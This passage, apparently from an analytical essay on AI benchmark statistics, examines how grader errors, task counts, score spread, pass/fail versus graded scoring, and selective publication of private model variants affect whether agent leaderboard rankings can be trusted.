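Dong and colleagues used these stronger tests to correct the scores of the top 30 agents. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the rate varied from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, which is more than luck would produce. Agents in neighbouring ranks are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, or one or two tasks, so the differences in grader error are larger than the gaps between their scores.

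The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. But deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. The new order of neighbours is therefore no more trustworthy than the old one. *UTBoost* (2025) had earlier improved the tests for the smaller SWE-bench Lite. The 30th-ranked agent's score fell only from 23.67% to 22.33%, but that was enough to put it behind the 31st-ranked agent, which stayed at 23.00%.

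Stronger tests did help to identify the leading group. Of the top 30 agents, 23 were in the first tier with the original tests, but only five were with the stronger ones. The 18 that dropped out remained almost indistinguishable from one another.

Graders can also reject correct work. An audit of OSWorld found that about one in six runs marked as failures should have passed. Dong and colleagues could only simulate the effect on SWE-bench, because nobody has published the false failures for each agent. When they gave every agent the same rate of false failures, correcting them did not separate any two neighbouring agents on the leaderboard.

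Changing the grader can change which agent ranks first. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four web-browsing agents, each labelled by experts and by automatic graders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first by the labels of an AI judge based on GPT-4o-mini. The judge passed 18% of the runs that experts had marked as failures. A rule-based grader made the opposite error, failing 42% of the runs that experts had marked as successes.

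Llama 3.3 had no runs in one of the four task groups, so Huang compared all four agents on the other three. On the expert labels, the top two agents were close, with Claude at 30.0% and GPT-4o at 27.6%, and their intervals overlapped heavily. Four of the six pairs of agents had a clear winner.

### Rankings that hold

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks. Each task has a checklist, with about 14 criteria on average, and the main score is the share of criteria met, averaged over three runs. Of the 36 pairwise gaps between models, 34 were significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The exceptions were the gaps between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol (1.2 points) and between GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 (1.9 points).

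The table groups the models into tiers in two ways. The looser grouping uses all 34 gaps, and the stricter one uses only the 27 with a corrected p-value below 0.001. Those 27 are also significant under Holm's correction.

| Model | Criteria met (%) | Tasks fully passed in one run (%) | Looser tier | Stricter tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4 | 9.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6 | 7.7 | 2 | 1 |
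| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5 | 8.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0 | 4.1 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7 | 4.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8 | 4.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0 | 2.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 | 2.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.4 | 0.2 | 7 | 5 |

The stricter grouping is safer because the tests treat the tasks as independent, although they come from ten imaginary companies, 16 from each. If the differences between two models had a correlation of just 0.05 within a company, the variance would be 1 + 15 × 0.05 = 1.75 times as large, and the calculated standard errors would be 24% too small. Fable's 3.8-point lead over Muse Spark would then probably not be significant, even before any correction.

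GPT-5.6 Sol's score also depends on the AI judge. Benchek and colleagues checked the judge against experts on 40 runs from each of three models and found an overall accuracy of 97.1%. They conclude that it doesn't inflate any model's score. But when the judge marked a criterion as met, it was right 98.4% of the time for Fable and only 91.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It recognised 98.1% and 96.5%, respectively, of the criteria that were truly met. An approximate correction is

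corrected score = score × precision/recall

where precision is the share of "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly met criteria that the judge recognises. This gives 56.6 for Fable and 49.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5 points below its published score. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but the error would be twice the model's gap to Muse Spark.

The choice of tasks could also bias the scores. Benchek and colleagues kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus and Gemini are also on the leaderboard, so their scores may be too low relative to the others.

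*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), another leaderboard, ran seven proprietary models twice on 64 tasks that involved diagnosing a database fault. The top three scored 68.8%, 64.1% and 63.3%, while the bottom two scored 30.5% and 19.5%. Intervals that allowed for related tasks separated the broad groups of models but overlapped for models ranked next to each other.

### Why some leaderboards resolve more pairs

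The number of tasks sets a limit on what a pass/fail benchmark can detect. If two agents disagree on m tasks and one of them wins all m, an exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)^m. This is 0.063 for m = 5 and 0.031 for m = 6, so the smallest gap that can be significant is six tasks, or 6/n. Srinivasan and Menzies applied the test to seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes detailed logs of agents' runs:

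| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest significant gap (points) | Unresolved pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 21.9 |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 40.1 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 67.5 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 79.8 |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 100 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 100 |

The third column gives the limit for a single pair, and the last gives the share of pairs left unresolved after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The gap needed in practice is larger than this limit because each agent usually wins some of the disputed tasks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a true gap must be about 20.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, even without correcting for multiple pairs.

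The best run on that benchmark cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the test couldn't distinguish the two. A buyer therefore can't tell from these 48 tasks whether the more expensive agent is worth five times the price.

The spread of the agents' scores matters as much as the number of tasks. SciCode has more tasks than SWE-bench Verified Mini but resolves no pairs, because its best and worst agents are only 9.2 points apart. Spread also explains most of the difference between APEX-Accounting and SWE-bench Verified. APEX resolves more pairs because its nine models span 32 points, while the SWE-bench top ten span 3.6. It does so despite a larger standard error, which is about 2 points for the gap between Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol, judging by the published interval, compared with 1.6 points for SWE-bench. As with score reliability, adding weak agents makes a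 leaderboard look better at ranking without helping to order the best ones.

Repeated runs and graded scores still make APEX's comparisons more precise. Its 160 tasks give about the same precision as 300 SWE-bench tasks would, assuming the same noise per task as in the SWE-bench top ten.

### What pass/fail scores throw away

On APEX-Accounting, five models from Opus to Gemini fully passed between 2.6% and 4.1% of tasks, which is too narrow a range to rank them, but they met between 32.4% and 48.0% of the criteria. Pass/fail scoring loses this information when most agents fail or most pass.

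ALE-Bench shows how pass/fail scoring can hide differences between agents when most of them pass. In each of its 40 programming contests, agents look for the best solution they can find to an optimization problem. The top ten models form three tiers when scored by contest performance. When Dong and colleagues converted the same runs to pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and the pass/fail score didn't record by how much.

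Partial credit for results below the pass mark didn't help, because the leading models were already above it. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's result split the newer models' top ten into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every contest. Dong and colleagues instead recommend a score with room above the reference:

score = log(result/baseline)/log(reference/baseline)

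The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and an invalid result scores 0. Suppose the result is a program's speedup, the baseline is 1 and an expert's speedup is 2. A speedup of 1.4 scores about 0.5, a speedup of 2 scores 1 and a speedup of 4 scores 2. This score restored the three tiers on ALE-Bench.

It doesn't help everywhere:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference (%) | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with graded score |
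|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3 | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8 | 4 | 3 |

On MLE-bench, pass/fail already separated the leading models, and a few extreme results made the graded score noisier. On SWE-fficiency, which measures how much agents speed up real software, giving partial credit for results below the reference helped most and produced five tiers. The benchmark's official score is also graded, but it produces only one tier because failed tasks dominate its harmonic mean. A graded score can therefore be worse than pass/fail if the benchmark averages it badly.

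Many tasks have no quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measurement with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and tau2-bench. They reran 13 of the 18 with four models, three times each, and kept the measurements. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, three models passed every time, but one had a median speedup of 10.9 and the other two had 1.3. Across all 13 tasks, graded scores separated just one more pair of models than pass/fail did, and that result was borderline.

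Graded scores also measure something different from pass/fail scores. A user who only needs a query to finish within a second gains nothing if it finishes in a tenth of a second. That user may do better to choose among tied agents by cost. Six of the tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 logged their token use, and their median use per run varied by a factor of 7.3.

### Publishing only the best private variant

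The bias at the top of a leaderboard gets worse if developers can test many versions and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs in the months they studied.

Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model to show that the bias arises even when the variants are identical. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

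LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replies that the two ratings have overlapping intervals. The margins of about ±21 imply a standard error of about 15 for the difference, so luck alone could easily produce a gap of 17 points. But that gap was enough to move the model past four others, and a developer who could hide the lower rating would have benefited.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

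LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. The simulation uses variants that differ in skill, so part of its gain comes from finding a better model. A developer who releases that model deserves the higher rating. But the search is still unfair to competitors who can't run one like it, and the winning variant may be better only at pleasing Arena voters.

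LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, to test nine. LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release.

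New votes reduce the bias from luck but don't remove it if the old votes still count. A bias of 11 points from 3,000 old votes would fall to 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones. Calculating the rating only from votes cast after release would remove this bias. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would also show readers how many variants there were, which they need to know to estimate the bias.
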